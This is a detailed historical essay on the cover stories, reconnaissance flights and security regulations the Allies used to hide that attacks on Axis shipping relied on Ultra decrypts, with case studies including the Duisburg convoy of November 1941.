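# Cover stories that disguised Allied action on Ultra intelligence

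## Why could acting on Ultra give it away?

Ultra was the Western Allies' name, during the Second World War, for intelligence obtained by solving high-grade enemy ciphers. Some British papers called it Special Intelligence. From the summer of 1941 it arrived in quantity, and often fast enough for commanders to act on it. Guarding the documents was not enough to keep it secret, because the enemy could see the results when commanders acted on it. If a commander used a decrypt (the readable text of an enciphered message that codebreakers have solved) to sink a ship, the enemy could ask how he had known where to look. So the Allies gave such attacks another believable source, such as a search aircraft that seemed to have found the ship by luck. That other source was the cover, and the false or partial account that went with it was the cover story.

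### The ciphers and what they carried

The codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London. The staff there grew from about 120 people in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), the transcript of a talk Harry Hinsley gave in Cambridge. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

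Most German decrypts came from Enigma, the family of cipher machines that the German armed forces used. When an operator pressed a letter, current ran through a set of rotors that turned as he typed, so the encryption of each letter kept changing. Two operators could read each other's messages only if their machines had the same settings. Each group of users had its own list of daily settings, called a key. At one time the Germans were using about fifty keys at once, for the army, air force, navy, railways and secret service.

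German cipher experts expected to lose a machine now and then. They thought an enemy who captured one might read a single key for a short while, but could not read many keys day after day. Bletchley did so with the help of operators' mistakes, captured material and the bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for the day's settings. According to Hinsley, Bletchley had usually broken the highest-priority keys by breakfast. For the rest of that day, staff could read each message in those keys as soon as a listening station intercepted it.

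The Italian Navy's C-38m, a Hagelin cipher machine, was much easier to break, and Bletchley did so in June 1941. Its messages gave the sailing times and routes of the convoys that supplied the Axis armies in North Africa. Hinsley's lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) gives 600 of these decrypts for July 1941 and 4,000 for July 1942, the busiest month. The American historian Harold Deutsch remarks in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* that it hardly mattered whether a tanker left from Naples, Taranto or Piraeus, because the British usually knew both its timetable and its course.

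In the Atlantic, the most useful decrypts concerned the U-boats' patrol areas, because the Admiralty's intelligence centre could then steer convoys around them. Deutsch writes that for about two months in the summer of 1941, when captured settings let Bletchley read the German navy's traffic with its ships at sea, U-boats attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys.

A Special Liaison Unit, a small party posted to a field headquarters, handled the last stage of delivery to armies and air forces. It received the text by radio in a British cipher. Its officer took the sheet to the commander, or to one of the few other officers cleared to see Ultra and told what it was. He waited while the recipient read it, answered questions if he could, then took the sheet back and destroyed it. The units also monitored how commanders used what they had read. There were about forty units by the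 end of the war.

### How an attack points back to a cipher

Suppose two tankers leave Taranto for Benghazi. After they sail, naval headquarters radios the escort a new course, enciphered on the C-38m, and Bletchley reads the order. No aircraft comes near the ships during the day, but that night bombers from Malta arrive at the right point on the new course and sink both.

An officer in Rome now has to explain the loss. A spy in the docks could have reported the departure, but not the course, which headquarters chose later. Direction finding locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several stations, but the escort had kept radio silence. A patrol might have found the ships by chance. If the officer doubts that, the remaining possible source of the leak is the order setting the course, which went out by radio.

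One loss of this kind proves little, because patrols do get lucky, but a run of losses is harder to attribute to luck. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary searching finds one convoy in five, while an attacker who reads the orders finds nearly all of them. Finding five convoys in a row would then be nearly certain if the cipher is broken, and a 1 in 3,125 chance if it is sound. Each unexplained interception multiplies the odds in favour of a broken cipher by about five. An interception is much weaker evidence if an aircraft was visible above the convoy beforehand, since a convoy that has been spotted is likely to be attacked whether or not its cipher is broken. The run of lucky sightings still has to be explained, but an investigator can attribute it to the enemy having a great many aircraft.

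Hinsley judged that if the Germans had confirmed that their cipher was compromised, they would have taken "not easy but not impossible steps" to make their system safe. The Italians sometimes warned them that Allied behaviour suggested the Allies were reading German ciphers, but the Germans dismissed the warnings. Had they listened, the loss of tankers sunk using a decrypt from the Italian machine could have led them to investigate Enigma as well, which carried U-boat orders in the Atlantic and army and air force traffic from Africa to the Russian front.

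The British had already lost a source by revealing it in the 1920s, when Stanley Baldwin's government published material from decrypted Soviet messages to make a political case and the Soviets changed their ciphers. Events in 1942 better showed how much the Allies could lose. Early that year the Germans moved their Atlantic U-boats to a separate key and to an Enigma that used four rotors at a time instead of three, and Bletchley could not read that traffic from February until December. In May and June, Deutsch reports, a single group of six U-boats intercepted five of six westbound convoys. By his account the Germans did not know that the change had cut off Allied codebreakers. They had also left other keys unchanged, including one that announced when U-boats left port and returned, so the Allies still knew roughly what the U-boats were doing. If the Germans had known that the enemy was reading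 Enigma, they would presumably have made more thorough changes.

Using Ultra to avoid the enemy could be as revealing as using it to attack. When the Allies routed convoys around the U-boats, there was no wreck for the Germans to investigate, but they could notice over the months that they were sighting fewer convoys with more U-boats at sea. Hinsley says this is why German suspicion was strongest in the Atlantic. Sending a search aircraft over a ship before attacking it could explain a single sinking, but the British needed a different cover story for the missing encounters.

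### Papers, talk and the deed itself

Ultra could leak through captured papers if the enemy overran a headquarters and found a decrypt, so a liaison officer waited to take back each sheet after it was read. It could also leak through careless talk in a bar, under interrogation or in a badly worded signal, so few people were told about it. But even if every recipient kept quiet and every sheet was burned, an attack could still give Ultra away, because the enemy would see that the bombers had found the right place in the dark. Cover stories were meant to guard against this.

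The German navy read British naval ciphers for years, then lost that source through a careless signal. According to Deutsch, U-boat headquarters sent its boats a message that showed its information came from decrypted British dispatches, and the British replaced the cipher. By the same account, the Royal Navy had for years ignored mounting signs that someone was reading its messages. The enemy's suspiciously good luck had not been enough on its own to convince an organisation that trusted its ciphers. This suggests that a single bold attack based on Ultra would not necessarily have given it away. It also shows that cover stories only had to give people who already trusted their ciphers a reason to go on trusting them, not prove that the ciphers were secure.

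### Who the cover was for

Cover stories were meant for both the enemy and the Allies' own people. Those meant for the enemy worked best when he could observe the evidence himself, such as an aircraft circling a convoy or a sighting report sent so that Axis listeners would pick it up. On the Allied side, far more officers needed the information than could safely know its origin, and a heading that credited a report to an agent or a prisoner let them use it without asking further.

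Cover stories for Allied personnel and for the enemy supported each other. A pilot who believed he had been on an ordinary patrol would say so if the enemy shot him down and questioned him. One story could also mislead both audiences. Churchill called the decrypts "Boniface", the name of an invented British spy. Deutsch explains the choice as a precaution, since enemy intelligence would assume that Churchill was relying on a super-agent if it came across the word. But some stories worked on only one audience. A report headed "Agent, Taranto" would satisfy a staff officer in Cairo, but not the investigator in Rome who knew that the tankers had changed course after they left harbour.

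The Allies kept Ultra secret even within their own services. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, describes how John Masterman wrote a secret report just after the war on the German spies whom Britain had turned and used to feed false information to Germany. The operation had relied on decrypts throughout, but Masterman could not mention Ultra in the report because many of the intelligence officers with access to such classified papers did not know it existed.

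### What the evidence is worth

Almost nothing about Ultra reached the public for nearly thirty years after the war. Occasionally a book or article claimed that the Allies had read Enigma, but Deutsch recalls that such claims usually appeared alongside other sensational ones of doubtful authenticity, and historians discounted them all. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, published a serious account in 1973, but it was in French and few people in Britain or America noticed it.

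The silence really ended in 1974 with *The Ultra Secret*, a memoir by F. W. Winterbotham, the Royal Air Force officer who had set up the Special Liaison Units. He wrote essentially from memory. Louis Tordella remarked in a classified review of the book that Winterbotham knew absolutely nothing of the technical side of codebreaking. That matters less here, because cover depended on how commanders received and used Ultra, which was Winterbotham's own area of responsibility. He is much less reliable on what particular decrypts contained and their consequences.

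Winterbotham claimed that Air Chief Marshal Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, lost his post just after winning the Battle of Britain because he could not tell his critics that Ultra lay behind his decisions. Hinsley, who had access to the files, found "no substance" in the claims that Ultra was of any value in that battle. If Hinsley is right, Winterbotham's explanation is doubtful. Several men who had handled Ultra also rejected Winterbotham's claim that Churchill knowingly let the Germans bomb Coventry.

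The first Enigma decrypts became public in 1977, and the official history followed in several volumes from 1979. Historians can now use the files, as Hinsley describes, to check which command received a given decrypt and when, what other intelligence it already had, and what orders it then gave. Claims about cover stories need this kind of check. The files may show, for example, that a search aircraft took off two hours after the decrypt arrived and flew straight to the convoy. Evidence of whether the enemy believed the cover story has to come from the Axis side.

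A writer in The Spectator (1984) complained that even the official historians worked from records that were fragmentary and "probably often actively misleading". Inward cover is one reason to take the complaint seriously, because a wartime report that credits an agent may be accurate or may repeat a cover story, and the document looks the same either way. Deutsch thought that historians writing before 1974 had frequently relied on such cover stories without knowing it. He also notes that Bletchley periodically destroyed its running logs of what the Germans knew, or thought they knew, about Allied forces.

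The more reliable witnesses also need checking. Deutsch, who wrote in the 1970s with few documents available, dated the arrival of the four-rotor Enigma to March 1943, about a year too late. Hinsley, in his Cambridge talk, counted the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941 among Ultra's successes, but Deutsch credited direction finding and the study of radio traffic patterns. In the same talk, Hinsley put the peak flow of C-38m decrypts at 2,000 a day, about fifteen times the figure in his lecture of the year before. The lower figure is better to use because it comes from a prepared text and refers to a particular month.

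## What did the rule on cover require?

The Allies eventually wrote the duty to provide cover into their security regulations. For the last year of the war in Europe, the rule was in paragraph 5 of Security Instruction B, which the British and Americans had agreed on and which took effect on 1 April 1944. The instruction applied in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, so British and American officers in a combined headquarters followed the same rules.

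The instruction survives as an appendix to *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a review by the US Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB). The board coordinated American communications intelligence (COMINT) after the war, and its security committee compiled the review while advising on how much COMINT foreign officers in NATO commands could see. The review is undated. Some of its pages are typed on a form dated 6 July 1951, and USCIB's *Addendum to Enclosure B* (1951) followed on 9 October, so the committee probably finished the review between those dates.

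### Clause by clause

Paragraph 5 begins with a general rule that commanders who acted on Ultra had to camouflage the action so that the enemy could not conclude it was "based on Ultra Intelligence alone".

The next clause prohibited taking any risk of compromising the source for "momentary tactical advantage," because losing the source would affect operations on every front.

The drafters cannot have meant "any risk" literally, because nearly every use of Ultra carried some risk, and they told recipients in the same instruction that Ultra was reliable and that they could act on it. But they did not define which advantages were more than momentary. Sinking one tanker might look like a momentary success at sea but prove decisive a week later, when a tank division ran out of fuel.

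The rule's most concrete demand was that no commander could attack a specific sea or land target revealed by Ultra unless "appropriate air or land reconnaissance" had also taken place. This applied to ships, dumps, airfields and headquarters, but not to the rerouting of convoys around U-boats, which was subject only to the general duty at the start of the rule.

Most fighting units had no authorised recipient of Ultra, so a headquarters that wanted such a unit to act had to turn the information into an operational order. The order had to be worded so that the enemy could not trace it to Ultra if they captured or intercepted it. It could never give the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that Ultra had revealed. Orders sent by radio had to be in a high-grade cipher.

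Exact details in an order were dangerous because the enemy could match them to his own signal. Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943) gives the example of an enemy regiment's exact location on a particular February night. Only a coded message could have revealed it, so if the enemy learned that the Allies had known it, he would change that code and probably every code built like it.

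That order, issued in Eisenhower's name in May 1943, concerned Y rather than Ultra, but its examples show how a staff could make intelligence less exact and still useful to troops. When a message showed that an enemy attack had been delayed by two hours, the commander was to tell his troops that reconnaissance had found a concentration of enemy forces and that they should prepare for an attack within the next three hours, or before noon. When an enemy battalion urgently requested ammunition that would not arrive until a known hour, the troops were to be told that, according to prisoners, convoys normally used the road between certain hours. The order also banned the phrase "reliable source", because the enemy had worked out what it meant.

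Some users needed exact details, such as submarine captains, who had to know where to wait. According to USCIB, the US Navy therefore sent its Pacific submarines specific information in secure ciphers, but never as decrypts. Its officers often used American slang in the messages to avoid suspicion about the source, and only one or two men aboard could see them.

The last clause of paragraph 5 dealt with pilots, whom the enemy might shoot down and question. A briefing officer could give them only details that were essential to the success of the operation and that the Allies might have obtained by other means, such as air reconnaissance. For example, if Ultra showed that the third ship in a line carried the fuel, the officer had to leave that out unless it could have come from another source, even though it would help the bombers.

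### What "alone" permitted

The word "alone" in the opening clause is better read as requiring that the enemy be able to account for the attack without supposing that anyone had broken his cipher. The clause could also be read as allowing him to suspect Ultra so long as he thought that reconnaissance had helped, but that reading conflicts with the rest of the instruction, which asked recipients to prevent any suspicion that the Allies were reading enemy messages.

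On that reading, Ultra could be a commander's whole reason for attacking, provided that something else could have been the reason. He did not need a second source that had really led him to the target, or evidence that the enemy had believed the cover story.

The rule as worded applied to each action separately, so a commander could comply every time and the enemy could still notice a suspicious run of lucky sightings.

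The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence*, issued in July 1944 for the Pacific and Asia, required camouflage that would keep the enemy from concluding that an action was based on Ultra at all. This was stricter on paper than the earlier wording, but it is doubtful that commanders behaved any differently, because the same regulations loosened the clause on reconnaissance by allowing "other suitable camouflage measures" instead.

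### From custom to regulation

Early in the war, the British disguised the source of high-grade decrypts. Brigadier Tiltman, the senior British liaison officer for communications intelligence in Washington, told the American reviewers that all such material had gone out as information from secret agents. This practice could hide the source, but a rule about cover for attacks, like paragraph 5, could work only if officers knew what they were protecting. An officer who believed he was reading a spy's report had no reason to send up an aircraft to hide the fact that a cipher had been broken.

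It is unclear when the British first put such a rule in writing. The earliest dated text with the familiar phrases is the U.S. Navy's *Control of dissemination and use of radio intelligence* (1942), which Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, circulated to his senior commanders in June 1942. It required them to ensure that the enemy could not trace an action "to this source of intelligence alone". King wrote that momentary tactical advantage was "seldom worth the risk", which is milder than the later ban on any risk. He did not ask for reconnaissance, and he reminded the commanders that the intelligence had no value unless somebody used it.

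In March 1943, King replaced the first version with the U.S. Navy's *Control of dissemination and use of communication intelligence* (1943). He kept both phrases and told staffs to avoid, when possible, exact dates, times, positions and names of enemy units in messages to lower commands.

The wording is too similar to the British wording to be a coincidence. King's 1942 letter already used "ULTRA" as a marking, and the British had been working with this intelligence for longer, so he may well have drawn on a British text. The British could also have borrowed from him.

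Written British regulations were certainly in force by the spring of 1943. On 17 May the War Department (1943) agreed with the Government Code and Cypher School, the organisation at Bletchley, to share work against the Axis armies and air forces. The agreement bound every British or American recipient of high-grade decrypts to the regulations that already applied where British forces were fighting. Neither country could change them without the other's consent. The attached copy of the regulations is dated 1 March, with the year incomplete.

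The British version already contains nearly everything in paragraph 5, including the word "alone", the warning about momentary advantage, the demand for reconnaissance and the care over pilots. Its general duty begins with "In general", which the 1944 text omits. The British version also makes the local commander responsible for ensuring that the enemy could not trace the action. Washington issued another set of rules in October 1943, which Security Instruction B replaced in April 1944.

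The clearest statement of the purpose of reconnaissance came last, in regulations for less valuable intelligence. The War Department issued them on 6 August 1945 to commands facing Japan, since the war in Europe was over. They covered intelligence from lower-grade codes, traffic analysis and plain-language messages, which the department grouped under the code word PINUP. Commanders were to carry out reconnaissance "sufficiently in advance of the proposed action" for the enemy to believe that the attack was based on the reconnaissance.

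Paragraph 5 had not stated that purpose. An aircraft that appeared over a convoy two minutes ahead of the bombers would have satisfied the paragraph's reconnaissance clause, but not the 1945 rule. The 1945 rule also covered the orders for the search flight. An intercepted order that sent one aircraft straight to a distant point at a precise hour could expose the source as surely as the order to attack. But the 1945 rule required reconnaissance only "whenever practicable", while the European rule for Ultra had allowed no exception.

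| Rules | What the enemy must not trace an action to | Momentary tactical advantage | Reconnaissance before an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Navy, June 1942 | This source alone | Seldom worth the risk | Not mentioned |
| U.S. Navy, March 1943 | This source alone | Seldom worth the risk | Not mentioned |
| British rules accepted by the War Department, May 1943 | Ultra alone | Justifies no risk | Required |
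| Security Instruction B, April 1944 | Ultra alone | Justifies no risk | Required |
| War Department, Pacific and Asia, July 1944 | Ultra | Justifies no risk | Required, unless other suitable camouflage takes its place |
| Lower-grade intelligence, August 1945 | This source | Not mentioned | Where practicable, and early enough for the enemy to credit it |

### The five types of protection

The American reviewers of 1951 sorted the methods that had protected the source into five types:

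1. Air or land reconnaissance before an attack on a specific target.
2. Another source as the vehicle for the information, such as a prisoner's interrogation, a sighting report, a deserter, or an agent's report that might be genuine or "manufactured".
3. Lower-grade communications intelligence, such as a Y report, that could take the credit for what a high-grade decrypt had shown.
4. Summaries and estimates for officers outside the secret, with conclusions drawn from decrypts but worded to give no sign of where they came from.
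5. Operational orders that left out all reference to the source and any precise time, date, place or target name.

Reconnaissance is the only item on the list that the enemy could observe and draw his own conclusions from. The others disguised what Allied officers read, and protected against the enemy only if he captured a paper, intercepted a signal or questioned a prisoner. This emphasis fits the reviewers' task, which was to advise on who could receive intelligence rather than on how to attack a ship. They judged the late-war regulations sound and adequate, but their evidence came mostly from reports by American officers who had handled Ultra, who could judge whether the rules were workable but were poorly placed to know what the enemy had thought.

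A later draft directive, USCIB's *Emergency and Operational Dissemination of COMINT*, defined suitable cover more narrowly, as substantially similar information from a genuine, less sensitive source. An invented agent's report, which the wartime list allowed, would not meet that definition.

### Hard cases

If a patrol that knew nothing of the decrypts happened to sight a convoy whose route headquarters already had from Ultra, the wartime rule allowed an attack, and the cover story would be true. But the sighting could explain only what the attackers could have learned from it. If the patrol saw the ships steering south at noon, that could plausibly explain why bombers found them further south that evening. It would not explain an attack in the dark further east if the ships had since turned that way on new orders sent by radio.

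The rule is harder to apply to a search that finds nothing. The clause required a commander to undertake reconnaissance but did not require the aircraft to see anything. If the crew missed the convoy in haze but the convoy's lookouts saw the aircraft, the enemy still had an explanation for the attack. If the aircraft passed fifty miles away, the commander had arguably met the reconnaissance clause, but he had broken the general duty because the enemy had only his ciphers to suspect. Such a search could be called not "appropriate", but paragraph 5 did not define the word. The 1945 wording handles both cases better because it depends on what the enemy would believe. Neither text deals with the effect on the Allied crew, who might report empty sea and then watch a strike force leave for the same area.

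The rule restricted commanders most when a target was urgent. Paragraph 5 made no exception, so a commander who could not arrange reconnaissance in time was supposed to let the target go. American liaison officers in Europe reported that a quick reconnaissance flight often solved the problem, but that in a few cases air commands attacked at once without cover, as when they added a village full of German troops to a day's list of similar targets. Such a raid broke the reconnaissance clause but may still have satisfied the general duty, because bombing one village among many did not suggest that the attackers had used a decrypt. Under the Pacific regulations of July 1944, a commander could have argued that the other villages were suitable camouflage.

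### Who could decide, and who could object

The commander decided whether to attack. Under the British regulations of 1943, the commander-in-chief was personally responsible for making sure everyone followed the rules. The officer in charge of the Special Liaison Unit had direct access to him and could advise him on the security of both using and handling Ultra, but the regulations did not give that officer a veto.

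American advisers in Europe were in a weaker position. General Marshall, the US Army's Chief of Staff, wrote to Eisenhower in March 1944 that specially trained officers would join each field command and advise on using Ultra without endangering the source. They would work under the command's own intelligence chief, so an officer who thought an attack reckless had to object to the staff he served on. In the Pacific, the special security officers answered to the theatre command for administration and discipline but otherwise represented the War Department's intelligence chief, which gave them somewhat more independence.

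Under the 1943 agreement, the Director of the Government Code and Cypher School at Bletchley had the final say on what Ultra went to commanders-in-chief in the field and could withhold anything he thought too dangerous to send. Once a commander had received Ultra, he had to apply to London or Washington, giving reasons, if he wanted to show it to more officers than the list allowed. Paragraph 5 did not require him to apply before sending bombers against a target that Ultra had revealed.

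The Americans argued over this discretion after the war. *Security Regulations* (1946), a paper from STANCICC, the committee that coordinated communications intelligence among the State Department, Army and Navy, records a subcommittee's response to new draft rules from London. The Navy members thought the British paragraph on operational use "too absolute in its prohibition". They argued that a commander often could not know in advance whether an advantage would be momentary, and that a tactical success might have large strategic consequences. They wanted wording like that of an existing Navy instruction, C.S.P. 1805, which required the officer taking action to weigh the possible gain against the danger to the source. It called for reconnaissance or other camouflage "where at all practicable", to which the enemy could reasonably attribute the attack. They thought only the area commander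 was close enough to watch how the enemy reacted and judge each case.

The Army members, Colonel McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Snow, wanted to keep the prohibition. They replied that any relaxation would lead to "multitudinous ill-considered and harmful operational uses". Their objection has some force, because the commander weighing the risk would also gain from the attack, while the loss of a cipher would harm Allied forces on every front.

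## How did search aircraft disguise attacks on Mediterranean convoys?

British commanders in the Mediterranean protected Ultra mainly by sending aircraft to find convoys they already knew about. *The Influence of British Operational Intelligence on the War at Sea*, Stille's 1994 paper for the US Naval War College, describes a pattern of such flights from July 1941. These flights predate the British regulations of 1943 that required reconnaissance, so the practice is probably older than the written rule.

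### From decrypt to strike

Hinsley gave the clearest outline of the procedure in answer to a question from his Cambridge audience. Before the British attacked a ship, he said, an aeroplane or submarine had to sight it and send a signal that the Germans and Italians intercepted. The crew had to be in the ship's path without knowing that anyone had put them there on purpose. Stille describes how the orders reached Force K, the squadron of cruisers and destroyers that the Royal Navy based at Malta from October 1941.

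The process began with a C-38m decrypt that gave a convoy's composition and timetable. By 23 June 1941, Bletchley was sending useful intelligence from these messages to the Middle East. The Mediterranean Fleet's intelligence centre was in Alexandria, but the vice-admiral in Malta also had to know about convoys within reach of the island.

Commanders then chose their targets, because they rarely had the strength to attack everything they could find. Hinsley imagined the staff in Cairo looking at seventeen ships and deciding which five to sink first. They had to arrange a sighting of the chosen ships before attacking any of them.

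A search order that gave the convoy's position would have revealed the secret to the crew or to anyone who intercepted it. An order to fly a patrol line that happened to cross the convoy's route at about the right hour avoided this and also allowed for errors in the timetable. A convoy making nine knots that left port an hour late would be nine nautical miles behind schedule, but a crew flying along the expected route in clear weather could still find it.

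Once the search aircraft found the convoy, the British needed the enemy to know it had been sighted. Lookouts might see the aircraft, and Axis listeners might pick up its signal. The listeners did not have to decipher the signal, since a short transmission from an aircraft close to a convoy is easy to recognise as a sighting report. A submarine that sighted a convoy had to rely on its signal alone, because it would normally try to stay unseen.

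The vice-admiral at Malta passed the intelligence to the commander of Force K as operational orders. According to Stille, the ships sailed only after an aircraft had sighted the convoy. The sequence mattered because the Italians were watching Malta and had learned of Force K's arrival within a day. If they had seen the cruisers leave harbour before any aircraft came near the convoy, the sighting could not have explained the sortie.

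After an attack, the British used further C-38m decrypts to confirm what they had sunk. The same traffic could help them check whether the enemy had seen the search aircraft that provided the cover, because a convoy might report an aircraft overhead, or a headquarters might warn a convoy that it had been seen, in a cipher that Bletchley was reading.

The orders could still contain more than an aircraft could discover. Rommel's Riposte's *Reports by HMS Aurora on actions of Force K, 1941* (2009), an introduction to the flagship's reports, notes that Force K received the sailing dates, hours and likely tracks of Axis ships. A pilot over the open sea could report a ship's track, but not when it was due to leave port. An officer who survived the loss of his ship might therefore have told an interrogator details that only a spy or a decrypt could explain.

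Hinsley's outline is better evidence of what commanders were supposed to do than of what they always did. He was answering an audience question and speaking broadly. For instance, he said that the British sank about 60 per cent of the shipping just before the battle of Gazala, which began in late May 1942, but Stille writes that Axis shipping to North Africa was practically unhindered that spring. Hinsley's claim that an aircraft or submarine sighted "every one" of the ships first may be just as imprecise.

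### Keeping the secret from the aircrew

The procedure protected Ultra from the enemy, but crews on British airfields talked to each other and would have noticed if one patrol line produced a convoy every time.

Many writers on Ultra say that commanders sent extra search flights over areas they knew to be empty. Crews on these flights would return with nothing to report, as crews often did, and the flight that found the convoy would look lucky. Neither Hinsley nor Stille mentions such flights in describing the procedure, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the sightings.

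Figures from 1940 give a rough idea of how many empty searches it would have taken to look natural. Between June and October, when the British had little intelligence on Italian movements, the Mediterranean Fleet made sixteen sweeps and, Stille reports, sighted the enemy three times. Warships rather than aircraft made these sweeps, but at the same success rate, commanders would have needed four or five empty flights for each one they knew would succeed.

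Hinsley said that Malta had only three reconnaissance aircraft. If he was right and each flew once a day, making one planned sighting of a convoy look ordinary would have taken them about two days.

Commanders did not have to arrange every flight that failed to find a convoy. Aircraft from Malta also photographed harbours and watched for the Italian fleet, and crews on those flights would usually see no convoy. Weather and mistakes would have spoiled some of the planned sightings. Commanders could also have rotated crews so that none had a suspiciously good record. An intelligence officer who compared all the crews' reports would still have seen the pattern, but he was more likely than the crews to be authorised to receive Ultra.

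Flights over empty sea did less to mislead the Axis. An Italian officer saw only the aircraft that came near his own ships or coast, so he could not count the searches that found nothing. He might well assume there had been many, as the British wanted.

### The Duisburg convoy

Force K's destruction of the Duisburg convoy on the night of 8 November 1941 is the best-documented of its attacks that followed an air sighting. The Italian Navy called the convoy BETA, but British writers usually name it after its largest ship, the German steamer *Duisburg*. Its seven merchant ships were carrying more than 17,000 tons of fuel, 389 vehicles, ammunition and other supplies to Tripoli.

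Most of the details come from two modern narratives: Defense Media Network's *Force K Annihilates the Duisburg Convoy* and naval historian Vincent O'Hara's *The Duisburg (Beta) Convoy Battle*, published on Regia Marina, a website about the Italian Navy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early November 1941 | Decrypts warn Admiral Cunningham, who commands the Mediterranean Fleet, that seven supply ships are due to leave Naples for Tripoli on 7 November. Malta receives the warning too. |
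| 8 November, afternoon | A Maryland, a twin-engined RAF reconnaissance aircraft from Malta, sights the convoy about 40 miles east of the toe of Italy. |
| 17:30 | Force K leaves Malta under Captain William Agnew. |
| 9 November, 00:39 | Agnew's flagship, the cruiser *Aurora*, finds the convoy about 135 miles east of Syracuse in Sicily. |
| 00:57 | Force K opens fire. |
| 01:06 | The Italian destroyer *Fulmine* sinks. |
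| 01:40 | Agnew orders his ships to cease fire. |
| 02:05 | Force K turns for Malta. |
| 10:48 | The British submarine *Upholder* torpedoes the destroyer *Libeccio*, which is picking up survivors and later sinks. |

Agnew's Force K had two light cruisers and two destroyers. The Italian escort had two heavy cruisers and ten destroyers, but it had no radar and had prepared for an attack from the air. The merchant captains thought that aircraft were bombing them and held their course while Force K circled them. Force K sank all seven merchant ships, and the only British damage was from splinters that hit one destroyer.

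Whatever the decrypts had revealed about the escort, Agnew did not know its full composition, and during the battle he mistook the heavy cruisers for destroyers. The flight was therefore useful for more than cover, since a pilot could report what a sailing order left out, such as the convoy's actual position and the warships around it.

The sighting was good enough to explain the interception. About seven hours passed between Force K's departure and its first contact, and a convoy making nine knots covers about 64 nautical miles in that time. Agnew could have used the Maryland's report to estimate where the convoy would be by midnight if it held its course, which it did. Force K's radar made the last part of the search easier.

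O'Hara writes that the Italians thought a night interception by surface ships was nearly impossible unless the attacker knew the convoy's exact route and speed. They therefore had good reason to ask how Force K got that information, and the Maryland offered an explanation that did not involve Ultra. It is less clear that they learned of the aircraft in time, since neither narrative records that the convoy's lookouts saw it or that Axis listeners picked up its signal.

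Three weeks later, the British magazine The War Illustrated (1941), in its issue of 29 November, credited the sighting to "an R.A.F. Maryland on reconnaissance". It described Force K as a patrolling force that had been ordered to intercept, although the ships had sailed from Malta after the sighting. It also counted ten supply ships in two convoys instead of seven in one. These may be ordinary wartime errors, but calling Force K a patrol made the meeting look less planned than it was.

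Force K's earlier failures probably helped the cover too. It had gone out after convoys on the nights of 25 October and 1 November and found nothing, so an Italian officer reviewing its record on 9 November would have seen a squadron that had succeeded on its third attempt.

### Was the sighting arranged?

Writers disagree about whether anyone arranged the Maryland's flight. Some call it fortuitous, meaning a routine patrol happened to give the British the cover they needed. O'Hara puts "discovered" in quotation marks, which implies the British knew what the crew would find. Defense Media Network places the flight straight after the warning to Malta but does not claim the warning caused it.

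Sources also disagree about Ultra's role in revealing the convoy. O'Hara writes that the British learned of it from decrypted German Air Force messages, but according to an editorial note in Regia Marina, the Italian naval historian Santoni denies this. If Santoni meant that no decrypt had revealed the convoy, the Maryland was the real source and the British had nothing to hide. If he meant only that the decrypted messages were not from the German Air Force, the warning could still have come from C-38m decrypts.

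The C-38m is the more likely source. Stille describes it as the regular source of Force K's intelligence and says German Air Force traffic only occasionally mentioned convoys. He also writes that from July 1941 British commanders had advance notice of almost every convoy that crossed the Mediterranean. They probably knew about this one, but it could have been an exception, so Santoni could be right.

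According to *November 9, 1941* (2019), on the hobby history site World War Two Daily, the RAF sent Adrian Warburton, a well-known reconnaissance pilot, over Naples to confirm what Ultra had shown. Either this was a different flight from the one on the afternoon of 8 November, or the writer has confused the two. Like a spy in the docks, a pilot over the harbour could not have learned the convoy's route, so this flight would have been poor cover without the later sighting at sea.

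An order to the Maryland's crew might not show whether the flight was arranged as cover, because a commander arranging cover would choose a patrol line that looked routine. It would be more useful to know when the warning reached Malta and whether anyone changed the day's patrols afterwards. Without that evidence, an arranged flight is the likelier explanation, because the warning came first and such flights were normal practice, but a lucky patrol is still possible.

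The Italians would have seen the same aircraft either way. If the patrol really was routine, the cover story was simply true.

### Cape Matapan, March 1941

The British had used air reconnaissance alongside decrypts before they could read the C-38m. In March 1941 the Italian fleet came out to attack British convoys carrying troops from Egypt to Greece. In the battle that followed off Cape Matapan, in southern Greece, the Italians lost three heavy cruisers and two destroyers on the night of 28 March.

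Cunningham had received several decrypts beforehand, from the German Air Force's Enigma and from an Enigma that the Italian Navy rarely used. They pointed to a major operation in the Aegean or the eastern Mediterranean, but Cunningham was unsure what the Italians intended, and Stille calls the intelligence "still ambiguous". According to standard histories of the battle, an RAF Sunderland flying boat then reported Italian cruisers east of Sicily at about midday on 27 March, and Cunningham took his battleships out of Alexandria that evening.

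The flying boat served as cover because it gave the Italians a reason to expect the British fleet. But Cunningham also needed its report. In November, the vice-admiral at Malta apparently knew the convoy's port, destination and sailing date. In March, Cunningham knew only that something large was about to happen, so sending out flying boats would have made sense even without the need to protect Ultra. The flight was therefore less clearly a disguise than a search for a known convoy was.

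The decrypts gave Cunningham time. Hinsley pointed out that a fleet in the Mediterranean might have to cover 750 or 1,000 miles to reach an enemy, and needed advance notice to do so. A sighting alone might have come too late for a fleet that was not ready to sail. This was a weak point in the cover story, because an enemy who knew how long battleships needed to raise steam might wonder how Cunningham had left so promptly. The Italians could have explained this by assuming that a British fleet with troop convoys at sea would be ready to sail.

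### The fuel ships of August 1942

The British attacked Axis fuel supplies heavily in late August 1942, when Rommel was preparing his last offensive in Egypt. Force K had been out of the campaign since a minefield crippled it the previous December. Stille reports that the British sank two tankers and three cargo ships carrying fuel in barrels. Rommel had been promised 2,400 tons of fuel before he attacked on 31 August, but only 100 tons arrived.

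In his London lecture, Hinsley credited Ultra with guiding this campaign. He said that in the second half of August the British destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo and 41 per cent of the fuel that the Axis sent to North Africa.

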